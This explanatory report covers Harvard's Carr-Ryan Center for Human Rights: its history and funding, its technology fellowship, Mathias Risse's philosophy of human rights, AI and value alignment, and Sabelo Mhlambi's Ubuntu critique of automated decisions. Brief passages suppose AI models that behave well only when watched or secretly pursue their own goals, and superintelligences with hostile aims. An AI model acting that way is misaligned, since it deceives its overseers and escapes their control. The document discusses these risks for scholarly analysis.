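# Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center (formerly the Carr Center) on AI, Surveillance and Human Rights

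## The center, its funding and its technology program

The Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights is a research and teaching center at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. It opened in 1999 as the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and took its present name in April 2025, after a $10 million gift from a longtime supporter, the venture capitalist Vincent Ryan. For most of its first two decades, it worked on genocide, torture, human trafficking and military intervention. Since 2018 the center has also run a Technology and Human Rights Program, whose fellows study how artificial intelligence (AI) and digital surveillance affect people's rights.

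The 70th anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) in 2018 prompted the center's move into technology. The philosopher Mathias Risse, who became faculty director that year, used the occasion to consider which problems should occupy the center for the next 70 years. According to a Harvard Kennedy School series on its digital work, technology attracted Risse partly because it keeps raising old philosophical questions. The Carr-Ryan Center gives practical reasons on the program's page. Aid workers can use satellite data to follow displaced people, and investigators can use image recognition to collect evidence of abuses. But authoritarian governments can use related tools to watch dissidents, and deepfakes (convincing fabricated videos or recordings) can destabilize public debate. Human rights advocates have mostly dealt with governments, but companies also hold power because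 much of what now happens to people's data happens inside them.

Most of the vocabulary comes from two United Nations documents. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), dated December 10, 1948, lists rights that belong to every human being. Risse calls it a moral blueprint for the UN, which was then three years old. The UDHR is not a treaty. Legal obligations come from later treaties, chiefly two covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Generally, only states can join these treaties.

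The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address the role of companies. John Ruggie, whom UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed to study the issue, published them in 2011. They have three parts: states must protect people from abuses by businesses, companies must respect rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) explains that, in practice, a company should find out how its activities affect people's rights and act on what it finds. The principles don't prescribe a method for finding out, and they are not binding on their own.

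A good deal of the program's research, including Latonero and Agarwal's, appears in discussion papers. Mark Latonero had been a technology fellow at the center in 2019-20, and Aaina Agarwal was a human rights lawyer who advised the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group. The center issued their paper on March 19, 2021, as number 13 of that year's series. Under the series' standard notice, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the school or of Harvard, and the papers have had no formal review and approval and are meant to get feedback and start debate. A discussion paper is therefore closer to a working draft than to a journal article. Its conclusions are not "Harvard's findings" or the center's position, though some of the papers are careful work and deserve to be judged on their merits.

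### Founding and early work

The center grew out of a small Human Rights Initiative inside the Belfer Center, the Kennedy School's center for science and international affairs. Greg Carr, a graduate of the school, gave $18 million to turn the initiative into a separate center, then the largest gift the school had received from a graduate. According to the Belfer Center's *Carr Endows New Center for Human Rights Policy*, Carr's interest in human rights took hold in 1996, when he met the Chinese dissident Harry Wu. He chose the Kennedy School largely because he was friends with Graham Allison, its former dean, who by then ran the Belfer Center. Carr's money came from the communications business, where he had co-founded Boston Technology, a telecommunications company, and chaired Prodigy, an early internet service provider. The center had no technology program until almost twenty years after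 his gift.

Michael Ignatieff was the founding director and Samantha Power the founding executive director. Power's book *A Problem from Hell: America and the Age of Genocide* (2002) came out of the center's long research project on how American governments responded to genocide in the 20th century. Power later became US ambassador to the UN and then head of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and is now back on the Kennedy School faculty.

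The Carr-Ryan Center's own history of the following years is mostly about war and foreign policy. In 2003 Ignatieff started a program on American exceptionalism, and Sarah Sewall started one on national security and human rights. A program on measurement followed in 2004, addressing the still difficult question of how to tell whether human rights are improving and whether a given organization contributed. By its tenth anniversary, the center's main subjects included genocide, counter-insurgency, intervention and the Responsibility to Protect, the doctrine that other countries may have to act when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. In 2010 it worked with the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative to launch the Satellite Sentinel Project, a public effort to monitor places at risk of violence. That project treated technology as a means of catching abusers, while the center's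 2018 program dealt much more with technology as a source of abuse.

Ignatieff left after winning a seat in Canada's Parliament in 2006. Sewall, Rory Stewart (from 2008) and Douglas Johnson (from 2013) then led the center before Risse. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported that Sewall had been appointed director, but the center's history lists Sewall as acting director. As of late November 2026, Risse is still faculty director, and Maggie Gates, who joined the center in February 2023, is executive director.

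### Money

Spenner and Vidhun reported in *HKS Human Rights Hub Renamed Carr-Ryan Center After $10 Million Donation* that Risse thought Carr's $18 million endowment had not been enough even for the center's "basic functionality". The center has to raise money for its initiatives independently of the university, and Risse explained that donors find it easier to see themselves in a particular activity than in infrastructure. Ryan's gift goes to infrastructure and is not restricted to any one program. The hope is that, with fixed costs more secure, Risse and Gates can ask other donors for the rest.

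Ryan was a founding supporter of the center, chair emeritus of its advisory board, and chairman of the Schooner Foundation, which funds work on human rights and global health. Harvard Kennedy School announced the new name on a Friday, the same day the Trump administration sent Harvard a list of demands that named the Carr Center among programs that it said "fuel antisemitic harassment or reflect ideological capture". The following Monday, the administration froze more than $2 billion in federal funding to the university. Risse had recently written a letter to the editor rejecting the charge that the center was fixated on Israel. He saw Ryan's gift as an acknowledgement that the center's staff had done good work in difficult circumstances.

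In its 2024-25 annual report, the Carr-Ryan Center describes Carr's and Ryan's gifts together as keeping its "organizational skeleton" in place in perpetuity. It lists professorships in human rights and the work of its programs, which include the technology program, as still needing funding. Endowments commonly pay out about 5 percent a year, so $10 million yields perhaps half a million dollars annually, enough for several salaries but not for a research program with its own scientists.

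In late November 2026 the Carr-Ryan Center had nine staff members below the two directors, including a fellowships coordinator. Three had titles linked to the program on global LGBTQI+ rights, which began in 2024. None of the nine had "technology" in their title, nor did any of the 15 affiliated professors and lecturers. So the technology program depends for its research mainly on Risse, on its co-director Shoshana Zuboff and on the fellows.

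### The technology program and its fellows

The Carr Center announced the first cohort, 15 fellows for 2019, under an initiative then named "Technology, Data and the Future of Life". Fatima Alam, a trust and safety researcher at Google, worked on content moderation, and Neal Cohen, the privacy director of the identity-checking company Onfido, studied how to build identity checks ethically. Teresa Hodge and Laurin Leonard worked on criminal background data to help employers hire former prisoners. Linda Eggert, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, wrote about machines that harm people on roads and battlefields. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh wrote about whether people have a right to an explanation when a machine makes a decision about them. The group also included Latonero and Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who later drew on the Southern African philosophy of Ubuntu to criticize automated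 decision-making.

Alongside the fellowship, Risse and Sushma Raman, then the executive director, ran a series of talks called "Towards Life 3.0". Early talks covered biotechnology and other future challenges, and the series became a regular webinar on ethics and technology. Schauble and Song's *HKS Carr Center Hosts Panel on Future of Technology* covers one session, a virtual panel with Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression.

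In 2024 the Carr Center announced that it would narrow the program to one theme for at least three years, "Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy: Who Knows, Who Decides?", and that Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, would direct the fellowship jointly with Risse. Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's name for an economy that extracts data about people to predict and steer what they do. Applicants must now propose projects that connect to Zuboff's 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and a 2022 paper of hers, and to Risse's 2023 book *Political Theory of the Digital Age*.

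The theme of surveillance capitalism gives the cohort a common subject, which the 2019 group lacked. But in its call for applications, the Carr-Ryan Center treats Zuboff's central claim, that a society can have surveillance capitalism or democracy but not both, as already shown, and asks applicants to explain how their projects align with the center's priorities. A skeptic could apply, but a program that recruits this way will probably produce more work that applies the thesis than work that tests it. The call also describes advances in AI as "merely feeding into the underlying structure of surveillance capitalism", which treats AI chiefly as a further stage of the data economy. The question of whether an AI system can be trusted to pursue the goals people give it fits awkwardly under that theme, though Risse has written about it.

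There were 15 fellows in 2024-25, including Helena Malikova of the European Commission's competition directorate, Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California and Victor Montori, an endocrinologist at the Mayo Clinic. Another fellow, Pariroo Rattan, a doctoral student at the Kennedy School, was studying how street vendors in India take up digital payments and biometric identification. The 2025-26 group, which the Carr-Ryan Center announced together with its other fellowships, had 17 members, including a former member of the Georgian parliament, a data scientist and several journalists. The 15 fellows for 2026-27 include Evelyn Aswad, Arthur Gwagwa, Andreas Haupt, Nathalie Maréchal and Linda Bonyo, who was also a fellow in 2024-25. Bonyo founded the Lawyers Hub, an organization that works on AI policy in Africa.

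The original three years end with this cohort. The 2025-26 announcement repeated the phrase "at least the next three years", so the directors may have extended the theme, or someone may only have reused the text. The center expected to open applications for 2027-28 in December 2026.

A fellowship lasts one academic year, from September 1 to June 30. Fellows meet online twice a month to discuss their projects and come to Harvard once a semester for a joint program of events. The center subsidizes travel but provides no other funding. On visits, fellows may sit in on classes, lead student study groups and sometimes use a shared office. Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, a writing sample of up to five pages, a list of publications and the names of two references.

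These terms shape the research. Because fellows are unpaid for ten months, they keep a job or rely on a grant or salary from elsewhere, and fit the project around it. That suits legal analysis, philosophy, policy proposals and reporting, and it suits people who can write from inside an institution they already know, such as a competition official or a civil liberties lawyer. It does not suit a large survey, months of new fieldwork or experiments on AI models, unless another body pays. Rattan's ethnography, for instance, was doctoral research. The terms also limit who can come, because activists and scholars without a steady income are least able to afford a year of unpaid work. Fellows who study the industry or agency that employs them bring expertise but may also have a conflict of interest.

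Technology fellows wrote or co-wrote nine of the 15 recent commentaries on one Carr-Ryan Center listing. Five of the nine have "privacy" in the title and only one has "AI". The subjects include data brokers, Google's market power, the American ownership of TikTok, and data collection as a threat to reproductive rights after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. These are opinion pieces, so they are better evidence of the fellows' interests than of their findings. Still, the program's work appears to be mostly on personal data rather than advanced AI systems.

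### Berkman Klein and the rest of Harvard

Harvard has several other groups in this area. In its 2018 series, the Kennedy School described a Belfer Center project on technology and public purpose, which was then looking at biotechnology and AI. It also described an online anthology on the ethics of algorithms at the Shorenstein Center, the school's center on media and politics. The most similar group is the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which celebrates its 30th anniversary in 2026.

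Risse's center focuses on human rights and runs its technology program alongside others on racial justice, LGBTQI+ rights and American foreign policy, while Berkman Klein focuses on digital technology. In *A Letter from Executive Director Alex Pascal*, Pascal describes Berkman Klein's purpose as making sense of the digital environment and ensuring that it promotes "human agency, dignity, and genuine connection". Dignity is a human rights term, but people at Berkman Klein also use frameworks other than human rights law.

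In *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (2018), a Berkman Klein report sponsored by the Canadian government, Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues measured AI against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Guiding Principles. They did this before the Carr Center had announced its first technology fellows for 2019. They looked at six uses of AI: risk scores in criminal justice, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, content moderation, hiring and essay grading. For each, they asked what difference AI makes to an institution that already affected people's rights. This approach would compare a criminal court that uses risk scores with the court as it worked before, including any unfairness, rather than with an ideally fair court. Without this step, they argued, both optimists and pessimists attribute effects to AI that already existed.

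Raso and colleagues concluded that AI affected privacy more than any other right. Equality, free expression, association, assembly and work came next, and they judged that the effect on these rights, too, had so far been more negative than positive. They also pointed out that an accurate system can still be unfair, because accurate data can carry old injustices into new decisions. Their ranking is a considered judgment based on six case studies of 2018 systems, and they took no measurements that would let a critic check whether privacy comes first. Their method of comparing an institution with how it worked before it used AI has held up better than the ranking.

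People moved between the two centers. Filippo Raso, the report's first author, joined the first Carr Center cohort, as did Latonero, who had been consulted on the report's method. The Carr Center said at the time that it would collaborate with Berkman Klein throughout the fellowship term. Mhlambi was already a Berkman Klein fellow when joining the Carr Center, and Rutgers (2021) introduced Mhlambi as a fellow of both centers for a talk that February. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) is a short notice that pointed its community to Mhlambi's Carr Center discussion paper. The Berkman Klein Center (2022) did the same for Aarathi Krishnan's discussion paper on whether humanitarian agencies can avoid locking people into future harm through the technology they bring.

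Since then Berkman Klein has built the kind of technical capacity that the Carr-Ryan Center lacks. In 2025 Berkman Klein hired Josh Joseph as its first chief AI scientist. Joseph set up in-house infrastructure for AI research and started projects to measure and constrain the agency of AI systems, meaning roughly how far they act on their own. Berkman Klein also held a workshop that year on TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows in real time what a chatbot infers about a user's age or gender and how its answers change as a result. Its applied engineering lab, which has its own technologists, released its first products for improving social media in 2025.

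AI is a common subject of the Berkman Klein Center's fellowships in 2026. When the center welcomed new fellows in the spring, Pascal described them all as working on questions about how people design, use and govern AI and how it affects them (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The autumn group has 15 new members, as many as the Carr-Ryan technology cohort, but its make-up is different. *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) lists at least four computer scientists. Marwa Abdulhai will study how people keep their agency when AI negotiates or writes for them. Sam Suri, a security researcher, will work on ways to confine misaligned AI models, those that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and on safeguards that rely on reading a model's internal workings. Others study empathy, religious guidance and the safety of young people. None of the 15 is on the Carr-Ryan Center's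 list of technology fellows for 2026-27.

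## Mathias Risse on human rights, AI and alignment

The center's technology fellows have mostly worked on personal data, but its faculty director, Mathias Risse, has been writing about superintelligent machines since 2018. He starts from an assumption that he thinks underlies the UDHR, that human beings rank above other forms of life and so deserve a kind of protection that other creatures don't get. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, Risse (2018) asked what would happen to that assumption if people had to live with machines smarter than themselves. He also wanted human rights advocates to deal with algorithms already in use, so he sorted the problems by how soon they might arrive.

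### Short, medium and long term

Risse's main short-term example was discrimination. An algorithm that advises on parole learns from past decisions, and if racism shaped those decisions, the algorithm will carry it into new ones. He thought technology affected the exercise of every right in the UDHR. Fabricated videos threaten free expression, for instance, and an AI system had already predicted verdicts of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. Risse expected higher accuracy to tempt courts to let such systems decide cases.

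Some of Risse's technical claims were too strong even in 2018. He wrote that algorithms do better than humans "wherever tested" and that they are "noise-free", meaning that they give the same answer whenever they get the same problem. But humans did better in many tests that year. And today's chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a parole board that relied on one could get different answers for the same case, as well as biased ones.

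In the medium term, Risse sees work as the problem. He argues that the rich used to need everyone else, as tenants on their land or as workers and customers for their factories. People who own data and capable algorithms might need none of them. Those who lost their place in the economy could then lose their political standing too, while the wealthy withdrew into company-run enclaves with excellent services. Risse concedes that every earlier wave of technology created more jobs than it destroyed, but he doubts this will happen again without a radical overhaul of education. He is more pessimistic about the United States than about Europe.

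Risse (2019), in *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, argues that people can demand a fair share because they cooperate in an economy and follow its rules, so people outside the economy would have no grounds for demanding social justice. This is doubtful, because young children and people too ill to work already have claims on their societies that don't depend on what they produce. Risse accepts that claims based on common humanity would remain, but thinks they would probably not move anyone to act. He may be right about the motives of the rich, but this is a weak argument about what people are owed. His advice to pursue social and global justice now, while people still depend on each other, doesn't require the claim that people outside the economy would have no grounds for demanding social justice.

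In the long term, people may have to live with machines that are their intellectual and perhaps moral superiors, a prospect that Risse (2019) called "highly speculative" in the abstract of the 2018 paper's journal version. Whether such machines would treat people well depends partly on an old dispute about reason. David Hume thought that reason doesn't settle what anyone should want. If he was right, a superintelligence could have any goal, including filling the universe with paperclips. Immanuel Kant thought that reason rules some goals out. On Risse's summary, Kant held that things have value only because rational beings choose them, so anyone who values anything must also value the capacity to choose. Other rational beings have that capacity too, so trampling on them is a kind of self-contradiction. If Kant was right, a superintelligence might be a moral role model.

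The argument is weakest where it moves from valuing one's own capacity to valuing everyone else's. A machine could value its own ability to choose and be indifferent to ours without any obvious contradiction. Risse doesn't rely on the argument, since many very smart philosophers reject it. He considers two other routes to safety. Several superintelligences might fear each other enough to set up a common authority, as people do in Thomas Hobbes's political theory, but that authority might do nothing for humans. Or a superintelligence might find the human brain astonishing and respect it. But Risse points out that animals have astonishing abilities too, and humans have mostly not respected them.

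### What Risse says about value alignment

Value alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values people want it to pursue. Risse thinks this problem arises long before anyone finds out whether Hume or Kant was right. The UN Guiding Principles apply to AI companies as they do to other companies, so an AI company should already be asking how severe the effects of its systems could be, who is most vulnerable and how victims would get a remedy.

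Earlier attempts to write down values for machines had little to do with the human rights movement. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, require a robot not to injure people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. They are too vague to build on. The 23 Asilomar Principles, from a 2017 California conference on beneficial AI, include human dignity and rights among the values that AI should respect, but have no link to the Guiding Principles. Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly complains that AI governance in general has, with some exceptions, overlooked human rights as an existing baseline.

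Risse proposes aligning AI with human rights, which have broad support around the world and which people in many cultures have put into their own terms. He also considers a rival approach, in which AI would absorb moral views from people everywhere to avoid what its supporters see as ethical imperialism. He doesn't refute it, and says the choice depends on one's view of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any hold universally. An advocate of the human rights approach could add that majorities in many places hold views about women or minorities that the UDHR was written to overrule, so crowd-sourced values might be least reliable where people most need protection. Risse expected China to take its own approach and had little hope of a unified solution.

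All this is about which values to choose, while much alignment research is about how to give a system the chosen values and check that it has them. A company could adopt the UDHR word for word and still produce a model that behaves well only when it expects someone to be watching. Risse says very little about this. In the Heidegger paper he describes alignment as creating "a particular code", and says a new problem starts once a superintelligence's own learning takes over. But today's large models learn from the start. Their makers shape them with examples and feedback, and can't simply write the values in.

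### Heidegger and the moral status of machines

In the Heidegger paper, Risse argues that two common presumptions about AI need heavy qualification. One is that, for now, AI is only a set of tools. The other is that the main danger is those tools becoming too much like their makers and turning on them. He draws his reasons from the 20th-century German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose Nazi sympathies Risse acknowledges.

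Heidegger thought that technology changes what people notice and care about. For example, the people who run a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine see the river as a supply of water power, whereas people crossing an old wooden bridge can see it as a thing in its own right. On this view, modern technology trains people to see everything, including each other, as a resource. Someone who judged AI's effect on human rights only by counting the good and bad effects of each tool would therefore miss a gradual change in how people see one another. This warning is useful but hard to test, because Risse doesn't say what evidence would show that such a change had happened or that AI had caused it.

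Risse answers the fear that machines will become like us with Heidegger's view that thinking is only part of being human. People also have bodies, live among others and care about things, so a machine doesn't necessarily become more human by becoming smarter. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew the stronger conclusion that computers manipulating symbols without a body could not realistically match the flexible competence of people and animals. That claim about performance now looks much less plausible, at least for work done in words and code. Heidegger's own point still holds, but it is less reassuring than Risse suggests, because a machine doesn't need to be humanlike to take someone's job or to be dangerous.

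If machines can be highly capable without being like humans, a simple division between humans with human rights and everything else may stop working. Risse goes through the main theories of mind to see whether any of them rules machines out:

- If minds are souls or some other nonphysical substance, it is hard to say why a body made of carbon could host one and a body made of silicon could not.
- If mental properties emerge when matter has the right organization, other materials might have that organization too.
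- Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays, much as a kidney is whatever does a kidney's job. On their view the case for machine minds is straightforward.
- Daniel Dennett thought that general AI was possible in principle but would cost too much. Risse replies that something simpler than a human could still deserve consideration.

Risse concludes that some machines will quite plausibly have moral status, possibly enough to warrant human rights protection. In *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, Risse and Livingston (2019) asked what superintelligent machines and humans would owe each other.

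The survey supports a weaker conclusion than Risse draws. Even if no theory excludes machine minds, we still wouldn't know whether a given machine has one. He also mentions the best-known objection to functionalism, John Searle's thought experiment, but then sets the debate aside. In the experiment, a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages, and people outside think he understands them. If Searle is right, a machine could describe feelings convincingly without having any.

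A further problem is that the scale Risse borrows from the philosopher James Moor ranks machines by how they act, whereas moral status concerns how others should treat them. At the bottom of the scale are machines whose actions merely affect people, followed by machines with ethical safeguards, such as a cash machine with a daily limit. Above them are "explicit ethical agents", which can weigh moral considerations, and at the top are "full ethical agents", which also have features like consciousness or free will. Risse thinks it implausible that explicit agents deserve no consideration at all. But a newborn baby has full human rights even though it can't reason about ethics, and a program that reasons about ethics superbly but feels nothing may have no interests that anyone could harm.

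### Epistemic rights

Risse's 2023 book, *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, is partly about epistemic rights, which protect people as knowers and as persons about whom things are known. Risse distinguishes four roles that people have: they look for information, help maintain the shared standards for finding it, are known to others as individuals, and belong to populations that others know through patterns in their data.

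The UDHR already contains rights for most of these roles, including privacy (Article 12), freedom to seek and share information (Article 19) and education (Article 26), but it does not protect people as part of a pattern. Its drafters were responding to the abuses of an industrial, paper-based world. By contrast, Risse (2021), in *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights*, cites figures putting the digital share of the world's information at a quarter in 2000 and 98% in 2013.

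In an interview for Carnegie Council's *AI & Human Rights* (2019), Risse argued that the value of data lies in patterns across many people's records. An insurer, for example, could predict whether a woman who posts nothing online is likely to fall ill by comparing the little it knows about her, such as her age and neighborhood, with the records of thousands of similar people. Her own privacy choices barely affect the prediction, because it relies mostly on data about others, who may all have consented. Risse argued that since many people produce these patterns together, the patterns should belong democratically to those people, rather than to each individual or to the company that runs the platform. This leads to the new right he considers most important, which is that people should have substantial control over the data that others collect about them.

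This might not help the woman in the example. A majority could vote to allow the insurer's predictions, perhaps because most people would pay less. She would need an individual right against certain uses of a prediction, which is closer to discrimination law than to shared ownership. In the book's chapter on these rights, *The Fourth Generation of Human Rights* (2023), Risse also proposes a right to be forgotten, meaning a right to have some information made harder to find through internet searches. That would help someone with an embarrassing past, but not someone whom a company knows only by inference. Risse acknowledges that his proposals lack detail and calls them "manifesto-style".

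The chapter ends by returning to the long term. Risse borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's term "Life 3.0" for beings that can redesign their bodies as well as their culture, and argues that humans living among them might need a right to exercise human intelligence at all. In his 2021 paper, he wrote more firmly that "we need" this right "as we progress into Life 3.0". To defend it, he draws on philosophers who argue that human life has meaning without a god. He reasons that if the human mind deserves awe on those grounds, a superior intelligence has reason to respect it too.

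As Risse admits, we would have to hope that the superior intelligence found this persuasive. This is the gap between Hume and Kant again. A right protects someone only if others respect it or can be made to, and humans might be unable to make a superintelligence do anything. So the right would protect humans only if someone had already solved the alignment problem.

### How this differs from safety and alignment research

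In *Reflections on the Occasion of the Renaming*, Risse (2025) calls the realization of human rights a globally shared responsibility, but this does not assign duties to anyone in particular. He is more specific in a recent commentary on AI's philosophical foundations, where he wants separate obligations for those who develop, deploy and operate AI systems, because otherwise a powerful institution can say that "the AI decided" and no one is held accountable for the harm.

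In practice, the duty in alignment research falls on AI developers and whoever chooses to fund the work. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), OpenAI has offered grants for research on aligning superhuman systems since 2023, and the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Grants can produce good research, but they don't give members of the public any claim against a company.

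Human rights scholars and AI safety researchers also differ on what counts as harm. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse describes how Chinese authorities use AI to generate risk scores that lead to the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. This requires no malfunction. A system that pursued its operators' goals more faithfully would do more harm, so alignment with the operator does not protect the people being watched. Safety researchers would also be alarmed by a laboratory model that secretly pursued its own goals, even if it had not yet violated anyone's rights. Many of them worry most about human extinction or subjugation, which, in AlgorithmWatch's summary of their view, dwarfs every other problem.

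These ideas of harm lead to different remedies. Someone wrongly kept in prison because of an algorithm's error needs an explanation, an appeal, release and perhaps compensation. Risse sees a new difficulty for human rights law here, because the version of the model that caused the harm may no longer exist when the case is heard. For safety researchers, since people can't be compensated for extinction, the remedy usually has to come before the harm occurs, through retraining a model, restricting it or not releasing it.

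Human rights researchers use testimony, documents, legal analysis and comparisons of how a system treats different groups. Alignment researchers run experiments on models, test them for dangerous behavior and study their internal workings. Risse relies mostly on philosophical argument, with some history and a couple of science fiction films. This is a reasonable way to ask what a machine's moral status would depend on, but it can't establish whether a particular model is deceiving its developers.

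Still, several researchers have worked across this divide. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, treat fairer algorithms and AI safety as parts of one problem. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, also co-wrote *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which makes a proposal close to Risse's. It argues that researchers on fairness and accountability often assume a consensus about values that doesn't exist, and suggests basing value alignment explicitly on universal human rights, because people across cultures already recognize them.

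AI companies sometimes defend the same limits as human rights groups. Olivier Alais, a Carr-Ryan technology fellow in 2025-26, wrote about Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to drop two safeguards under pressure from the US Department of War. One of them was a ban on mass domestic surveillance. The ban limits what customers may do with a model, so it protects people from other people, but it doesn't show that the model itself has good values.

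### Do human rights tell a machine what to do?

Someone who accepts human rights as the correct values can still object that they conflict with each other and leave too much open to guide a machine. For example, Risse wants a right to have governments and companies act against the systematic spread of falsehoods, and he also wants to keep the existing right to seek and share information. A system that moderates posts has to balance the two thousands of times a day, and neither right specifies where to draw the line.

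Risse now accepts much of this. In his commentary on AI's foundations, he warns against treating human rights as "a finished algorithm", and notes that people interpret a right differently depending on whether they think it rests on dignity, interests, agency or political legitimacy. He proposes using rights as side-constraints where a mistake would be grave and irreversible. A side-constraint limits how anyone may pursue a goal, rather than being another goal to weigh against the rest. The areas he names are loss of liberty, denial of essential benefits, large-scale political manipulation and lethal force.

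This deals with part of the objection. Prohibitions conflict less often than duties to provide things, because a system can usually obey many prohibitions at once by declining to act. An AI system can refuse both to select people for killing and to run a campaign of political deception. But declining isn't always possible or harmless. If a parole system makes no recommendation, the prisoner stays in a cell until someone else decides, and if a hospital system won't rank patients, the shortage of beds remains. In such cases rights can require a hearing, reasons and an appeal to a human being. These protections are valuable, but they don't determine what the decision should be. Developers would still need some other account of good judgment for most of what a general-purpose AI system does.

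### The long-term case in late 2026

In the 2019 interview, Risse said that engineers saw no time horizon for general AI, but also that most experts seemed to think it very likely within two decades. "Highly speculative" was therefore already a cautious description, and it no longer fits machine intellect. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, Al-Rodhan (2026) starts from the premise that AI is approaching forms of cognition that match or exceed human intelligence, and asks what moral status advanced machines should have. That premise is much easier to defend now than when Risse first wrote.

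Risse thinks things have gone badly politically. In his commentary on global governance, he reviews the 2018 agenda and argues that regulation serves human rights only where a government can enforce its rules, has leading AI developers within its reach and is committed to rights. In his view, China lacks the commitment, the United States lacks the governance and the European Union lacks the technology. He would support a global moratorium on developing the most advanced AI systems, but calls it a wish because he has no theory of how to bring it about.

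Risse sees a "structural stalemate" over moral status, because philosophers have thoroughly mapped the positions on consciousness and none of those positions can defeat the others. So he recommends treating the question as one of moral risk. If an AI system were conscious, treating it as mere property would be a catastrophe, but companies could also use talk of "model welfare" to resist transparency. He would have governments avoid designs that resemble gratuitous cruelty, make companies explain their welfare claims, and put human beings first unless there is strong evidence of competing moral claims. He doesn't say what would count as strong evidence, and it is hard to see what could if the stalemate over consciousness is as deep as he thinks.

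## Sabelo Mhlambi's case for Ubuntu in AI governance

Risse judges a machine's moral status mostly by its mind, while Sabelo Mhlambi, one of the center's first technology fellows, thinks personhood depends on how one treats others. His July 2020 discussion paper, *From Rationality to Relationality*, uses Ubuntu, a Southern African philosophy in which one becomes a person through relations with others, to explain what is wrong with automated decision systems, such as software that scores defendants or job applicants.

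Mhlambi argues that Western thinkers defined personhood by rationality, and that engineers built AI to that standard. He thinks Ubuntu offers a better standard, in which people gain and lose personhood through their relationships. He therefore concludes that when automated systems harm people, the harm is fundamentally a violation of relational personhood.

### Rationality as the mark of a person

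In the paper's abstract, Mhlambi blames the Western view of personhood for wrongs including colonial markets, racism and sexism, and says that the AI industry reproduces them. He was more concrete in a BU Today interview, *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*. He said Europeans justified ruling Africans and indigenous people by denying that they were rational. He also said Europeans praised liberty while keeping slaves, and praised free markets while forcing Africans and Asians to trade on European terms.

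Europeans did argue this way, but that doesn't show the standard was wrong. A colonial official who thought Africans irrational was mistaken about Africans, even if reason makes someone a person. A better objection is that any serious test of rationality will exclude some human beings. The UDHR avoids this problem. Its first article describes people as endowed with reason and conscience, but they have their rights by birth.

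The claim that engineers built AI to this measure is partly right. Textbooks often define AI as the study of rational agents, which choose whatever action they expect to work best. But the harms Mhlambi describes mostly come from imitation. His own example, sentencing software, copies the bias of past judges, as Risse's parole algorithm does, and would do so whatever its engineers believed about personhood. The history does help explain why people trust the result. A judge may take a score as neutral because a computer produced it, and Mhlambi is right that this makes the copied bias harder to see.

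### Becoming a person through others

Ubuntu is usually summarized by the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) explains that, for Mhlambi, people must maintain their personhood by serving their community. Personhood rests on social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who damages any of these may become "akumuntu lowo", not a person, while remaining biologically human, and can later regain the status. Accel AI's *Introduction to Ubuntu Collectivism Theory Applied to AI Ethics* (2022) repeats a proverb from Mhlambi's paper that shows how demanding this standard is, about a man who passed people building a hut and did not stop to tie a knot.

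This is an awkward basis for human rights, which are supposed to protect thieves and torturers too. If dignity depended on personhood, and wrongdoing cancelled personhood, a prisoner might have no claim against being beaten. Mhlambi presumably doesn't want that, since dignity is one of his pillars. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests a way out, which is to define dignity as the capacity to relate to others communally, since a thief still has that capacity. But then rights rest on something people can't lose by behaving badly, and the personhood they gain and lose is closer to reputation.

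Wright thinks the same test applies to machines, so an AI system would gain or lose personhood according to how it serves the community. This seems doubtful. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, starts from the more plausible view that chatbots simulate human social life without sharing in it. Wright's view could also let companies escape blame for harm, because the software they sold would be the wrongdoer. In the BU Today interview, Mhlambi puts the duty on companies, which he says belong to the community and must choose people over profit.

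### Five critiques and one example

Accel AI lists Mhlambi's five critiques of automated decision systems:

1. Their makers exclude marginalized communities from design, decisions and funding.
2. Bias affects both the data and the choice of which features of a person to use.
3. The systems make existing imbalances of power worse.
4. They dehumanize people by turning their digital selves into commodities.
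5. The resources and power needed to build them are in few hands.

Most of these objections don't depend on a theory of personhood. A statistician can object to biased data, and a competition lawyer to concentrated power, without one. Wright's example of predictive policing, which he uses to explain the paper, helps show what Ubuntu adds.

Suppose a city's police use software that decides where to patrol based on past arrest records. Officers make more arrests where they patrol more, those arrests go into the records, and the software sends the officers back to the same streets. Someone who cares only about individual rights can already object on several grounds. Residents of those streets get stopped more often than equally law-abiding people elsewhere, which may be racial discrimination. The police may be collecting data on them without good reason. And a man stopped because of a forecast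 may never learn about the forecast, so he can't challenge it.

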